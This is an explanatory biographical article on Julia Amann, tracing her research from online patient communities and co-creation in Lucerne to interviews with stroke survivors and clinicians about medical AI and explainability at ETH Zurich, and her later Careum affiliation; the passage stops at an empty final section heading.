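# Julia Amann: from health communication to the ethics of medical AI

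## Who is Julia Amann, and what is documented about her career?

Julia Amann is a health communication researcher in Switzerland whose later work concerns the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine. As a doctoral student in Lucerne, she studied online communities where people with disabilities and chronic illnesses exchange advice. She then joined the Health Ethics and Policy Lab at ETH Zurich, where she interviewed stroke survivors and clinicians about medical AI and wrote about how much doctors and patients need to know about why a computer made a prediction. A 2026 paper lists her affiliation as the Careum Foundation, a non-profit organisation for health education in Zurich.

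The order of these stages is clear, but many of the dates are not, because the evidence is mostly author lines on papers, plus some lecture slides and one self-introduction on a web forum.

### Health communication, bioethics and the black box

Health communication is the study of how patients, professionals and the public produce, exchange and understand health information. A researcher in this field might ask why patients misread a leaflet. Amann studied what happens when people with spinal cord injuries share experiences on a message board. Researchers answer such questions using interviews, surveys and the messages themselves.

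Bioethics asks what people ought to do in medicine and the life sciences. Much of it uses four principles from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*: respect for the patient's autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Bioethics and health communication meet when a researcher asks the people affected by a moral problem what they think of it. Their answers cannot settle what is right, but they can reveal worries that the people who write the guidelines had not thought of. A good part of Amann's work at ETH was research of this kind.

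The technology in question is usually a clinical decision support system (CDSS), software that helps clinicians with diagnosis, prognosis or the choice of treatment. Older systems check each patient against rules written by experts. Amann, Vayena and colleagues (2023) explain in *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence* that an AI-based CDSS instead learns from data to generate predictions or recommendations. Such a system might use a stroke patient's scan and medical history to estimate the chance of recovery. When they wrote, clinicians rarely used these systems in practice, and many never got past the proof-of-concept stage.

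It can be hard to understand how a model that has learned from data reaches its results. In logistic regression, an old statistical method, each factor, such as age or blood pressure, has its own weight, so anyone can look up how much it raised or lowered the result. An artificial neural network may contain millions of weights, and a single one means nothing to a doctor. Researchers call such a model a black box because they can see its inputs and outputs but can't follow the steps between them.

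*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) defines explainability as a characteristic of an AI system that lets a person reconstruct why the system produced a given prediction. Some models, such as logistic regression, are explainable by design. For black boxes, which lack this property, developers can apply a second method that approximates an explanation, though usually a less accurate one.

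In 2020 Amann and colleagues complained that writers often used explainability, interpretability and transparency as synonyms, and they chose to use "explainability" for all three. *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a review from September 2026, uses the word more narrowly, for explanations that physicians can understand, and uses "interpretability" for how clear the model's inner workings are. In Amann's wider sense, the person who wants the explanation may be a doctor, a patient, or a developer looking for a fault.

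### Lucerne and Nottwil

Amann gave the fullest statement about her education in *Julia, our moderator from Austria*, an undated greeting to the members of a Swiss online community for paraplegics. She wrote that she was working on her doctorate at the University of Lucerne and Swiss Paraplegic Research, a spinal cord injury research institute in nearby Nottwil, and that she had "a background in health communication and marketing". She signed with her first name only, but the employer, the subject and her Twitter handle, @amannju, leave little doubt that she is Julia Amann. She also moderated the community's forum, where she looked after the German and English content.

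"Background" could mean degrees in both subjects, or a degree in one and a job in the other. She held a master's degree by October 2017, when *Views of Community Managers on Knowledge Co-creation in Online Communities* (Amann and Rubinelli, 2017) listed her as MSc. It is unclear where she took that degree or in what subject. The paper reports on interviews with people who run online communities for people with disabilities. Her marketing background fits its topic, knowledge co-creation, in which patients, professionals, researchers or firms produce new knowledge together. The idea has roots in marketing and management research, and Amann and Rubinelli wanted to see whether it worked in health care.

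The start of her doctoral study is also undated. Amann conducted all the interviews for that paper herself, between October 2015 and June 2016, and the interviewer is described there as a PhD student in health communication. If she was already a PhD student when the interviews began, she had started by autumn 2015.

In 2016, Amann, Zanini and Rubinelli published *What Online User Innovation Communities Can Teach Us about Capturing the Experiences*, a review of what health care could learn from online groups whose members help to improve products. *Democratising Healthcare*, which Amann wrote alone in 2017, discussed how digital health technologies could give patients a more active part in their care. Mike Bewick chose it as an Editor's Pick of the *European Medical Journal*, and in his recommendation he insisted that technology-assisted care must include the people it often leaves behind.

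The title of her thesis and the year of her doctorate are unclear, but she most likely received the doctorate between October 2017 and September 2019. She was still listed as "MSc" in October 2017, but the undated information sheet for her stroke study at ETH lists her as "Dr." Participants normally receive such a sheet before they agree to take part, and the study's interviews began in September 2019.

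Both ends of that two-year window are slightly uncertain. Journals take months to publish, so Amann could have passed her examination while the 2017 paper was in production. Researchers could also have revised the information sheet during the study, which ran until February 2020. She had her PhD by April 2021 at the latest, because the slides for *Striving for interdisciplinarity*, a talk she gave that month, list it with her name.

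### The Health Ethics and Policy Lab at ETH Zurich

Amann worked in the Health Ethics and Policy Lab on PRECISE4Q, an EU-funded project on AI prediction models for stroke. Her 2021 slides include the project's grant number. Effy Vayena leads the lab, whose fields include bioethics, social science, medicine, data science and law, according to ETH Zurich's job advertisement *Post-Doctoral Researcher in the Health Ethics and Policy Lab*.

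Amann had probably arrived at ETH by September 2019, when the interviews for the stroke study began under an approval from ETH's ethics commission with a 2019 file number. She conducted all but two of the interviews and sat in on the other two, which a research assistant held in Italian. She could have started well before that, because the last of her Nottwil papers covered here dates from October 2017 and nothing here documents the months between.

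In the 2023 stroke study, Amann and her colleagues describe her as "a health communication researcher" with training in qualitative methods (collecting and analysing interviews and similar material). They attribute the team's expertise in bioethics to Vayena, Alessandro Blasimme and Kelly Ormond. By then, Amann had already been first author of an ethical analysis of medical AI. The label "AI ethicist" therefore fits what she published better than it fits her training or her own description of her profession.

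Her departure from ETH is harder to date than her arrival. The 2020 explainability paper gives ETH as her address. So do *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022), which returned to the subject in February 2022, and the stroke study of January 2023. She may well have worked at ETH until at least January 2023, but the addresses do not prove it.

An author's address on a paper is the institution that the author credits for the work. Researchers who change jobs commonly keep the old address on papers from the old job, sometimes with a note about the new one. They can also hold two posts at once, or keep a guest affiliation long after the institution stops paying them. Amann finished the stroke interviews in February 2020, and the paper came out almost three years later, on 11 January 2023. The ETH address on it is good evidence of where she did the research, but weak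 evidence of where she was working when it was published.

The slides from April 2021 are older but better evidence in this respect. Amann put an ETH e-mail address on the last one for her audience to write to, and people seldom give out an address they are about to lose. On the strictest reading, she left ETH between April 2021 and March 2026, when the paper with the Careum address appeared. If she was still at ETH when the stroke study came out, that range narrows to a little over three years.

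### The Careum Foundation

*Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (Bürger, Besouw and colleagues, March 2026) grew out of a three-day workshop in Hanover in February 2025. The organisers invited researchers with a track record in either trustworthy AI or meta-research, the study of how scientists do science. "Trustworthy AI" is the European policy term for AI that meets requirements such as human oversight, robustness, transparency and fairness. The workshop had 29 participants and the paper has 29 authors, so Amann very probably attended.

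Her address on the paper is Strategy & Innovation, Careum Foundation, Zurich. The numbers that link authors to institutions are easy to misread in such a long list, but the institutions follow the order of the authors, and Careum comes where Amann's should. The next entry, an institute for preventive medicine at the University of Bern, could be a second address of hers or could belong to a neighbour on the list, so a post in Bern is only a possibility. Another author, Sara Kijewski, has an ETH address, so Amann could have listed one too if she had still wanted to use it.

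Careum's website supports part of this. Its undated list of leading staff, *Personen*, names Carmela Flury as the foundation's head of Strategy and Innovation, so the unit exists. The ten people listed are heads of units and subsidiaries. Amann is not among them, which means only that she did not lead one when Careum drew up the list. Her job title and starting date remain unclear, and she could have moved before or after the Hanover workshop.

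Careum is a non-profit foundation that dates from 1882. Its educational offerings reach more than 11,000 trainees and students in health care, according to Careum's *Fully committed to the world of healthcare as a non-profit foundation*. It also runs a publishing house and a centre for health literacy, meaning people's ability to find, understand and use health information. Digital transformation is one of its three strategic fields. Its innovation work covers new teaching methods, more efficient ways of organising care and improvements to the organisation itself, according to Careum's *Committed to innovation in health, education and social affairs*.

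None of this establishes that Amann works on AI at Careum. The 2026 paper is evidence that she still takes part in research on medical AI, which may be part of her job or separate from it. Health literacy is closely related to health communication, the field she started in.

### Collaborators

Her main co-authors fall into groups that match the stages of the career:

- Lucerne and Nottwil, to 2017: Sara Rubinelli, who wrote both the 2016 review and the 2017 interview study with her, and Claudia Zanini, who joined them for the review.
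- ETH Zurich, 2019 to 2023: Effy Vayena and Alessandro Blasimme on explainability and on the stroke interviews, and Kelly Ormond on the interviews.
- Charité university hospital in Berlin, from 2020: Dietmar Frey and Vince Madai, both of whom worked on the 2020 and 2023 papers.
- The wider group of 2022: Dennis Vetter of Goethe University Frankfurt and Roberto Zicari, among others, in connection with Z-Inspection, a process in which a team from several disciplines assesses one AI system against the EU's requirements for trustworthy AI.
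- Careum, 2026: Valerie Bürger of the Berlin Institute of Health at Charité, first author of the workshop paper.

Rubinelli, Amann's co-author in the early years, also commented on earlier drafts of *Democratising Healthcare*, which Amann published under her name alone. Amann thanked her for the comments, along with Nicola Diviani, also of Lucerne, and Nadine Häusler of the University of Zurich.

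Amann worked with Madai throughout the later stages of her career, including after she left ETH. He co-authored the explainability papers of 2020 and 2022, the stroke study and the 2026 workshop paper, where his name comes last, the senior author's usual place in medical papers.

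## What did her early research on online patient communities find?

In her doctoral research, Amann asked whether online patient communities can help design health care, as customer communities help companies design products. One of her examples was Lego, whose adult fans hacked the software of its Mindstorms kits and shared their own versions online. The company invited them to help with product development when it could have taken them to court. Patients were also inventing things and sharing them online, but health care organisations made little use of this.

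Her thesis, *Open innovation communities in healthcare*, appears under 2018 in the list of PhD alumni from Swiss Paraplegic Research (2025). "Open innovation" is a management term for using ideas from outside a company as well as from its own staff.

The concept of patient participation connects this business idea to medicine. It traditionally means that patients take an active part in their own care, such as by choosing a treatment with their doctor or managing a chronic illness at home. Amann and Rubinelli extended it to include patients who help plan services, products and research for other people. Amann later applied this broader meaning to AI, calling for patients to take part in its development.

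The other concept is knowledge co-creation, a term they use only when people build on each other's experience until they have a new method, device or service. They gave the example of Nightscout, a community of people affected by type 1 diabetes who built a mobile system for monitoring the disease. The software is open source, so anyone can use it and change it. If one member of a forum asks how to put on trousers and another recommends a tool, the two have exchanged support but haven't created anything new.

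### Rubinelli and Zanini

Sara Rubinelli, who co-wrote both main studies from these years, came to health communication from the humanities. She has a degree in classics and philosophy from Milan and a doctorate from Leeds on argumentation, persuasion and rhetoric, according to the University of Lucerne's *Prof. Sara Rubinelli, PhD*. She is a professor of health sciences at Lucerne and leads the Person-Centered Healthcare Group at Swiss Paraplegic Research.

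Rubinelli probably supervised Amann's thesis, but this is unconfirmed, as the alumni list doesn't name supervisors. The Swiss School of Public Health (SSPH+) lists her as the supervisor of a later Lucerne thesis by Enxhi Qama, who is on the same alumni list, so she did supervise doctoral students there. The division of work on the 2017 interview study also looks like one between a student and a supervisor. Amann recruited the participants, conducted the interviews and wrote the first draft, while Rubinelli helped with the interview guide and the analysis and commented on the manuscript.

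Claudia Zanini, second author on the 2016 review, finished her own Lucerne doctorate that year, on how doctors and patients exchange views in chronic pain consultations. Amann kept publishing with Zanini and Rubinelli after her thesis. Rubinelli's publication list includes joint papers from 2019 to 2021 on hearing loss from loud music, family caregivers and how health professionals tell patients about a poor prognosis. A 2020 participatory design study is the closest to the subject of the thesis. It helped choose the content of apps for people with spinal cord injury who are at risk of pressure sores.

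### What companies had learned

For the 2016 review, Amann and colleagues turned to the business literature because few researchers had studied patient communities as a source of inventions. They did a scoping review, which maps the research on a topic and usually doesn't grade the quality of each study. They searched seven databases for articles in English from 1995 to 2014 and, of the 11,868 records left after removing duplicates, kept 144 studies. Most of these were about private companies, and more than half had appeared in the last three years of the period.

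They sorted the studies into three overlapping groups. The largest, with 82 studies, dealt with the users and their communities. Some people took part because they needed the product or wanted a prize, others because they enjoyed taking part or hoped for recognition, and most had mixed motives. Prizes for individuals attracted more participants but did not get them to work together. In communities of any size, a small core of members usually wrote most of the contributions. Clinical researchers would worry about such a self-selected group, but some management researchers saw it as an advantage because companies looking for ideas want enthusiastic participants.

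Another 81 studies looked at the companies. Running a community took a lot of staff time and money, and only a small percentage of attempts to gather users' ideas succeeded. Some managers feared leaking secrets or losing control.

The remaining 50 studies covered the ideas and what became of them. Most reported success. Some found that online communities produced more and better ideas than ordinary market research, in less time and at a lower cost per idea.

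Most studies reported success, which is odd if most attempts fail. A likely explanation is that companies and researchers prefer to write about projects that worked. Lego and the computer maker Dell were each the subject of several studies. Amann and her co-authors acknowledged that they had not assessed the quality of the studies or allowed for publication bias. The review is therefore a useful guide to what companies have tried, but poor evidence that a hospital would get its money back from such a project.

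Amann and colleagues advised health care organisations to check, before building an online community, that they could afford to keep it going, and to agree on its aims with everyone affected. Agreement is harder to reach in a hospital than in a toy company, because nurses, surgeons, managers and patients want different things. For example, Lisa Crites, a breast cancer patient, developed a shirt that protects women from infection when they shower after a mastectomy, whereas a doctor might simply tell them not to shower. Amann and colleagues recommended "stakeholder dialogues", meetings where the people affected discuss the research evidence alongside their own experience and try to agree on what to do.

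Once the community was set up, they wanted organisations to choose reliable technology over the latest technology, and to treat members as partners whose knowledge counts. They also wanted active moderation, because a person with type 1 diabetes who follows a bad idea could be seriously harmed. They had not found this reason in the business studies, since a bad idea for a product such as an MP3 player just wastes some time.

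It is hard to say how much freedom this leaves patients. Tal Golesworthy, an engineer with an inherited disorder of the aorta, did not want lifelong drug treatment, so he designed a support for the vessel instead. In 2004 he became the first patient to have one implanted. If he had first proposed the idea in an online patient community, a cautious moderator might well have deleted his post.

Amann and her co-authors gave less guidance on how to choose among patients' ideas and how to measure success. Even in business, researchers did not agree on how best to pick out promising ideas. For health care, the authors suggested judging the quality of the information behind an idea as well as its novelty and usefulness. They left open for future research whether taking part helps patients cope, improves care or saves money.

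### The view from the forum

Amann was a moderator of the Swiss Paraplegic forum, an online patient community. In her greeting to members, she asked them to send her their questions, concerns and ideas. She told them she strongly believed that digital technologies could bring citizens, professionals and researchers together, and that she had recently become interested in 3D printing and open source code.

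Amann was hardly a neutral observer when she began to study online patient communities. She and Rubinelli disclosed that they were both active in one of the communities in the 2017 study. Swiss Paraplegic Research, which employed them and paid for the study, had started that community on behalf of the Swiss Paraplegic Foundation. Their involvement gave them practical knowledge of how a forum works. It also gave them some interest in showing that such forums are useful, and they probably knew at least one of the people they were studying.

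To find the others, Amann went through the first 100 results of a Google search for English-language communities. She found 22 that fitted, twelve for spinal cord injury and ten for disability in general, and wrote to all of them. Ten did not reply, two declined, and two showed interest but then stopped answering. That left eight communities, and she did nine interviews because two moderators of one community took part. Five were by video call, three by e-mail and one in person. She also read the forum rules and compared how often people viewed posts with how often they replied.

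The managers liked the idea of co-creation and encouraged it. They said it happened in their communities but could give hardly any concrete examples. One community had a section for members' ideas with very little activity, which its manager blamed mainly on the website being hard to use. Another manager thought more people would join in if companies came to the forum and asked for their opinion. The most enthusiastic story was about people who design splints and braces for 3D printers and give the designs away, but the manager who told it had seen this outside the community. The managers mostly expected members to make suggestions and experts to develop the products.

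Companies rarely got in touch. Most requests from outside came from students or health professionals in training who wanted participants for their research. They typically posted questions, collected the answers and left without telling the members what they had found. "They just use us," said one manager, who still thought the contact was worthwhile because the students would become doctors, nurses and engineers and could learn something from disabled people.

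Managers had heard some members complain about free research and about being treated like guinea pigs. Several communities had a separate area for research requests or checked who was asking. One refused all such requests, partly to protect its members and partly because the organisation behind it wanted to recruit them for its own studies. The managers advised researchers to avoid long questionnaires, make taking part more fun and share the results.

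Nine interviews are enough to show that these attitudes and complaints exist but not how common they are, and Amann and Rubinelli did not claim otherwise. A more serious problem is that 14 of the 22 communities did not take part. Managers who disliked researchers had little reason to reply, so the finding that managers welcome collaboration is shaky, as Amann and Rubinelli partly acknowledged. The finding that managers rarely saw co-creation is stronger, because people this keen on it would presumably have mentioned any good examples. They may still have missed some, since members could also message each other privately.

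Amann interviewed no ordinary members, so what the study reports about their feelings comes from the managers. The counts of views and replies did confirm that far more people read than write. The authors should have been more careful when they wrote that members who resent research requests, unlike the managers, "do not always see the big picture", because nobody had asked those members. Someone who is tired of surveys may understand the big picture and conclude that researchers benefit more than members do.

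Amann and Rubinelli also suggested that managers and other very active members are likely to be "lead users". This is Eric von Hippel's term for people who need something before the rest of the market does, and who would benefit so much from a solution that they invent one themselves. If that is right, researchers looking for inventive patients can go to an existing community and save the cost of building one. Nike occasionally does this with NikeTalk, an independent forum for basketball fans.

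The interviews offer little support for the suggestion. Amann asked the managers about innovation, but the study didn't test whether they were ahead of other patients or had invented anything. The authors relied on earlier research in which lead users contributed more to online communities than other people did. It doesn't follow that most heavy contributors are lead users, since some people post a lot because they are kind or have the time.

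Their advice to researchers does not depend on this theory. They recommended approaching a community through its manager, involving the manager throughout the project and discussing the results with the members afterwards. They also warned that a manager can influence how members understand a project and whether they take part.

### "Democratising Healthcare"

Amann submitted her single-author article in September 2016, three months after the last interview, and it appeared in January 2017, before the interview study. The article is much more optimistic than that study. Amann argued that the internet gives patients a role in health care beyond their own treatment. They can read medical journals once available only to professionals, and they share what they know in online networks. When enough patients describe what a treatment did for them, their accounts become a body of evidence that doctors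 and researchers can use. Some patients also design devices or help run studies.

One of her examples was e-NABLE, a network of more than 1,500 engineers, parents, health professionals and others who provide disabled children with cheap 3D-printed hands and arms. Some of the designs are so simple that the children can assemble them. Artificial intelligence appears only in the opening list of new technologies, next to nanotechnology and 3D printing.

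She concluded that digital technologies are breaking down the traditional hierarchies of health care, but her evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. The article is a narrative review, in which the author selects studies to support an argument, and its examples show what some patients have done but not how many do it. Amann also wrote that the evidence on the long-term benefits of these technologies was inconclusive. Better information gives patients limited power if others still decide which treatments to offer and which products to make, and the managers she had just interviewed mostly described such an arrangement.

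The article is more convincing about the risks. Patients may act on bad information, and doctors may feel that a well-read patient threatens their authority. Amann also asked who has the right to analyse what people write on a message board or type into a search engine, and whether those people can later withdraw that right. She considered these questions more urgent as drug companies and insurers, which have their own commercial interests, moved into digital health. Asking patients for consent before anyone opens their records would solve part of the problem.

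Older people, ethnic minorities and people with low incomes or little education may have no access to these tools, or may lack the knowledge and confidence to use them. If they are already in worse health, moving services online could widen the gap in health between them and others.

Amann also discussed the criticism that digital health can lead to victim-blaming. An app that nudges people to look after themselves treats illness as a matter of personal behaviour, even where poverty or bad housing helped to cause it. This shifts responsibility from the state to the patient. Better access to digital health would not solve the problem, because a person with a good phone who uses the app every day can still live in a damp flat.

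As a remedy, she recommended in rather general terms that professionals, researchers and policy makers get involved and pay special attention to disadvantaged groups. In the interview study, she and Rubinelli were more specific about access. They suggested combining online co-creation with face-to-face methods such as focus groups, so that people who don't use online communities could take part too.

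## How did stroke research bring her to medical AI at ETH Zurich?

Amann's earliest documented work on AI was for the EU stroke project PRECISE4Q. The Health Ethics and Policy Lab was one of the partners, and by September 2019 Amann was interviewing stroke survivors, relatives and clinicians for the project. She already knew how to interview from her doctoral studies. There is no record of why she took the job or how she heard of it.

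### Vayena's lab

Effy Vayena, the lab's founder, took a doctorate in medical history at the University of Minnesota and later worked for several years at the World Health Organization, according to Sciana Network's *Effy Vayena*. She founded the lab in 2015, according to the Norwegian Centre for E-health Research's *Effy Vayena*, and moved it from the University of Zurich to ETH in 2017. She still directs it and has also been an ETH vice president since January 2026.

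One of the lab's early projects was an ethical framework for handling health data, which the Swiss Personalized Health Network (SPHN), a national research programme, published in June 2017. Alessandro Blasimme and Ania Sitek led the research for it under Vayena's supervision, according to SPHN's *Responsible Data Processing in Health Research* (2017). Its principles were not legally binding, but researchers had to follow them to get and keep the network's funding.

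Blasimme has a philosophy degree from Rome, where he wrote a dissertation on how a democracy can deal with moral disagreement. During his doctorate in bioethics, he studied the governance of stem cell research and trained in molecular biology laboratories. He joined Vayena's lab in 2015, according to his *Curriculum Vitae ac Studiorum*.

A health communication researcher was not an unusual hire for the lab, whose staff also included Kelly Ormond. Ormond had practised in the United States for more than 25 years as a genetic counsellor, helping patients understand genetic risks and tests. She joined the lab in February 2021, according to *Kelly Ormond*, a profile by the Geneva science foundation GESDA. That was a year after Amann's last stroke interview, so Ormond probably worked only on the analysis and the paper.

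### PRECISE4Q

In a stroke, a blocked or burst blood vessel damages part of the brain. The PRECISE4Q partners wanted to predict each patient's risk of stroke, the best treatment, the likely success of rehabilitation and the chances of returning to work and social life. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, they planned to train models on genetic data, brain scans, insurance records and information about people's working lives, and build those models into clinical decision support systems (CDSSs).

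The Charité university hospital in Berlin led the project, which began in May 2018 with 5.9 million euros in funding for four years, according to Charité's *Personalisierte und optimierte Versorgung von Schlaganfallpatienten* (2018). DFKI's *PRECISE4Q*, a page by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists eleven partners, including universities in Dublin, Tartu, Linköping and Graz, the Institut Guttmann in Spain, the German health insurer AOK Nordost and ETH Zurich. ETH's share of the funding was about 467,000 euros, or 8%, according to Opendata, web and dolomites' *PRECISE4Q*, a private website's copy of EU data.

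By October 2022, when the last reporting period ended, the Charité team had developed a tablet program called STAR that recommends acute stroke treatments to doctors. Linköping University had a prototype "digital twin", a simulation of a person's body that responds to changes in exercise, diet and some drugs. Both examples come from CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, which describes most partners' work but leaves out ETH's.

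Still, the lab's task was probably to write three of the reports that the project had to submit to the EU. CORDIS's *Personalised Medicine by Predictive Modeling in Stroke for better Quality of Life* lists two reports on ethics, one of them about the oversight of health research that uses big data, and an "empirical study on attitudes towards personalized medicine". The list doesn't name authors, but ethics was the lab's speciality and the third report sounds very much like Amann's interviews. The project's publications also include a 2018 article by Vayena, Blasimme and Glenn Cohen on the ethics of machine learning in medicine, so the lab was writing about medical AI at least ten months before Amann's first interview.

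Dietmar Frey, who coordinated PRECISE4Q, passed both German state examinations in law before he studied medicine and became a neurosurgeon. He has been building the Charité Lab for AI in Medicine since 2016, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin AI research institute. Vince Madai also worked on the project in Berlin. He studied medicine at the Charité and medical ethics in Mainz and Montreal, according to Upgrade 100's *Vince Madai*, and has a PhD in medical neuroscience. He now heads the "Responsible Algorithms" research group at the Berlin Institute of Health.

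There is no record of how Amann met Frey and Madai. The simplest explanation is that they worked on the same project. Their first joint paper covered here, on explainability, came out in 2020, while that project was running. They could have met earlier, but nothing suggests it.

### The interviews

The sheet that told participants about the study, PRECISE4Q's *Einstellungen und Erwartungen an Künstliche Intelligenz im Bereich Schlaganfall* ("Attitudes and expectations towards artificial intelligence in the field of stroke"), lists Vayena as head and Amann as coordinator. Amann also led the analysis. She read the transcripts line by line and labelled the passages by topic. She and Blasimme then grouped the labels into themes, which the whole team reviewed.

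Amann and colleagues recruited participants in Germany and Switzerland through their professional contacts and through associations of doctors and patients. They held 34 interviews and dropped one because the stroke survivor kept straying from the questions. The remaining 33 interviews averaged 40 minutes and included 34 people: 14 health professionals, 14 stroke survivors and six relatives. Half of the professionals were physicians, and most of the others were physiotherapists. The survivors were 47 to 80 years old, and eight had had their stroke more than five years earlier. No one mentioned direct experience with medical AI.

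Amann first asked people about stroke and stroke care, and then about what they understood by AI. Before asking about their hopes and worries, she gave them a vignette, a short description of how a doctor would use an AI-based CDSS with a fictional patient. She did not correct people who misunderstood what AI was, because she wanted them to speak freely. The team was also interested in what people imagined because it used the sociology of expectations, which holds that people's expectations of a new technology help determine whether and how it develops.

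The team sorted the answers into four roles for AI. The table gives the number of people who described each one.

| Role | Health professionals (14) | Stroke survivors (14) | Relatives (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative assistant that collects and passes on patient data | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Decision support that offers options for the clinician to weigh | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Clinician's "right hand", whose recommendation stands unless the clinician rejects it | 11 | 7 | 0 |
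| Autonomous system that chooses a course of action, with little chance for the clinician to step in | 9 | 8 | 4 |

People did not necessarily want the roles they described. Autonomous AI came up most often, mentioned by 21 of the 34 people, but few of them thought it realistic in the near future. Many were thinking of robots that operate on patients or care for them. The four roles overlap, so a difference of one or two people in the table is not meaningful.

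The range of answers makes the other findings harder to interpret. The vignette described software that helps a doctor decide, but a survivor who feared that AI would make care less human may have been picturing a robot at the bedside. Amann and her co-authors therefore argued that discussions of liability, fairness or explainability should specify what the AI system is for, because a program that fills in forms raises different questions from one that recommends surgery.

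They acknowledged that people who like technology may have been more willing to take part, and that their own follow-up questions about ethics may have steered the conversations. They finished the interviews just before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have made people more aware of ethical issues in medicine. The release of ChatGPT, almost three years after the last interview, was probably a larger change, because many patients have now used AI themselves.

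### Who decides, and what patients should know

Most participants were positive about medical AI and expected it to make decisions faster and more accurate. They also wanted clinicians and patients to keep making the decisions, and a human to be able to correct the system at any time. They thought the clinician should be responsible if something went wrong, although some thought developers should share the blame when the software was faulty.

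One professional already has no way of checking the results of the program that monitors patients for irregular heartbeats, yet would still take the blame for an error. Another worried that doctors would stop trusting their own judgement. They already order MRI scans when they are sure of the diagnosis, and they might eventually be unable to manage without AI.

Some philosophers argue that if an AI system is better than doctors at a task, doctors ought to defer to it. Amann and her co-authors replied that clinicians are unlikely to hand over decisions they remain morally and legally responsible for. That prediction is probably right, but it doesn't address the philosophers' claim about what doctors should do. If the system is better, some patients will be worse off when cautious doctors overrule it.

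A newer survey offers limited support for the interview findings on this point. Baldus, Wiesmann and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' views on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, gave questionnaires to patients who had MRI appointments at the university hospital in Aachen in 2022 and 2023, and 198 completed them. Asked about their own diagnosis, 48% wanted the doctor to take the AI result into account when unsure, 33% wanted the doctor always to take it into account, and 19% wanted the doctor to decide independently of it. The doctor made the diagnosis in all three answers, so the survey couldn't show whether any patients would have preferred to leave the diagnosis to the AI.

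Amann's participants disagreed about whether doctors should tell patients that they had used AI. One professional compared it to telling patients about a drug's side effects, and said they should hear roughly what data a prediction comes from and how reliable it is. Others feared this would confuse or overwhelm people, especially in an emergency. A stroke survivor called the demand for complete information "a bit stupid" and thought trust was more important. Another pointed out that nobody asks patients which books their doctor may read.

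The disagreement depends partly on whether AI is more like a drug or more like a book. A program that lists options for the doctor to consider is fairly close to a textbook. The comparison works less well when a program's recommendation stands unless the doctor rejects it, because the program then directly influences the treatment and patients have a stronger claim to know about it. Amann and her co-authors did not count the people on each side or link their answers to the four roles, so the study can't show whether participants saw it this way.

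In the Aachen survey, 84% wanted to know about the use of AI in at least one area, while 16% wanted no information at all. 81% wanted to know about its use in diagnosis and 75% in treatment decisions, but only 45% in deciding the order in which patients are seen. Most patients therefore seem to favour disclosure, but a minority, like the people Amann met, do not. Baldus and colleagues surveyed too few people with little schooling or a migration background, so the percentages may not hold for German patients in general.

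The two studies agree less on fairness. Some of Amann's participants hoped that AI would be more objective than people. One professional wanted decisions to depend less on assumptions about patients who are old, or merely "old on paper". Another agreed that AI might make care fairer but wondered whether fairer was always more humane, and whether a smoker with a nicotine addiction had brought a stroke on himself. In Aachen, only 28% approved of AI for triage, where staff decide which patients come first and such assumptions could do a lot of harm. The survey did not cover reasons, but patients may not want a computer to decide that they have to wait.

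### Problems that AI would not solve

Stroke survivors and relatives spent much of the interviews talking about fighting with insurers, getting dressed, going back to work and coping with mental health problems, and they did not expect AI to change any of this. One survivor said that the health system was good at high-tech medicine but couldn't "get a grip on normal medicine", meaning family doctors and specialists. A professional said that a computer might find the best rehabilitation therapy for a patient, but there would still be too little outpatient physiotherapy to provide it.

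Some improvements people wanted did not need AI. A relative was tired of filling in the same questionnaire at every new doctor's office when the data could be on the patient's insurance card. Putting it there takes compatible record systems and somebody willing to pay for them.

Others expected AI to save time but doubted that patients would get any of it. A survivor who volunteered with patients thought hospitals would use the savings to cut staff and leave human contact to volunteers like him. He imagined a future patient lying in a sterile room and seeing a human being once a day, "if he's lucky".

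Amann and her co-authors concluded that developers should find out what patients and clinicians need before building anything. They criticised "AI solutionism", the belief that enough data and machine learning can solve any problem. This was a fairly independent position for a study funded by PRECISE4Q, whose own final report raised the prospect of "massive reductions in direct and indirect health care costs".

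The survivors may have been too pessimistic about one problem, getting information after they leave hospital. In *Information leaflets vs artificial intelligence*, Tvrda, Burton and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT's answers to common questions about stroke with texts from British stroke charities. The 60 participants did not know which was which. Stroke survivors and carers preferred the AI answer in 49 of 100 comparisons, and clinicians in only 34. The charities had no dedicated online text for two of the 15 questions, one of them about the side effects of stroke medicines.

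Clinicians and researchers found the charities' texts more empathetic, but survivors' ratings showed no such difference. Amann's participants valued talking to someone and feeling understood, which a leaflet can't offer either, so this result doesn't contradict them. It suggests that clinicians are poor judges of what stroke survivors will find cold, and that researchers should ask survivors themselves, as Amann did. The Glasgow study covered only information, so it doesn't show whether AI should help choose a treatment.

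### Other work at ETH

Amann and her co-authors wanted patients and the public to have a say in how medical AI is developed and in the rules for it. They cited a review in which only 38% of AI ethics guidelines reported involving the people concerned. They asked developers and policymakers to pay particular attention to vulnerable and disadvantaged groups, and admitted that involving these groups can be difficult.

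For that difficulty, they cited "Too Vulnerable to Involve?", a 2021 article by Amann and Joanna Sleigh. It discusses the challenges of using research to involve vulnerable groups in the "co-production" of public services, which is closely related to the knowledge co-creation she had studied in Lucerne. One survivor in the stroke study had aphasia, a language impairment common after a stroke, and the recording was so hard to transcribe that the team relied on Amann's notes. People with severe aphasia would have found it even harder to take part in a 40-minute interview, and they may have different views on a computer that helps to decide their treatment.

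Also in 2021, Amann was the sole author of a chapter on machine learning in stroke medicine, written for a book on AI in brain and mental health edited by Fabrice Jotterand and Marcello Ienca. The chapter is about predicting and preventing stroke, the earliest of the four stages that PRECISE4Q covered. CORDIS lists the chapter among the project's publications.

In April that year Amann gave her talk on interdisciplinarity, subtitled "On evolving roles and finding common ground in digital health". The slide text is mostly headings and links, so it shows her examples but not her argument. She pointed her audience to an ethics resource platform at ETH, to Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme, which brings ethics into computer science courses, and to three projects on the ethics and law of new technologies. She linked to the lab's page on PRECISE4Q under the heading "My experience".

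## What have she and her collaborators argued about explainable medical AI?

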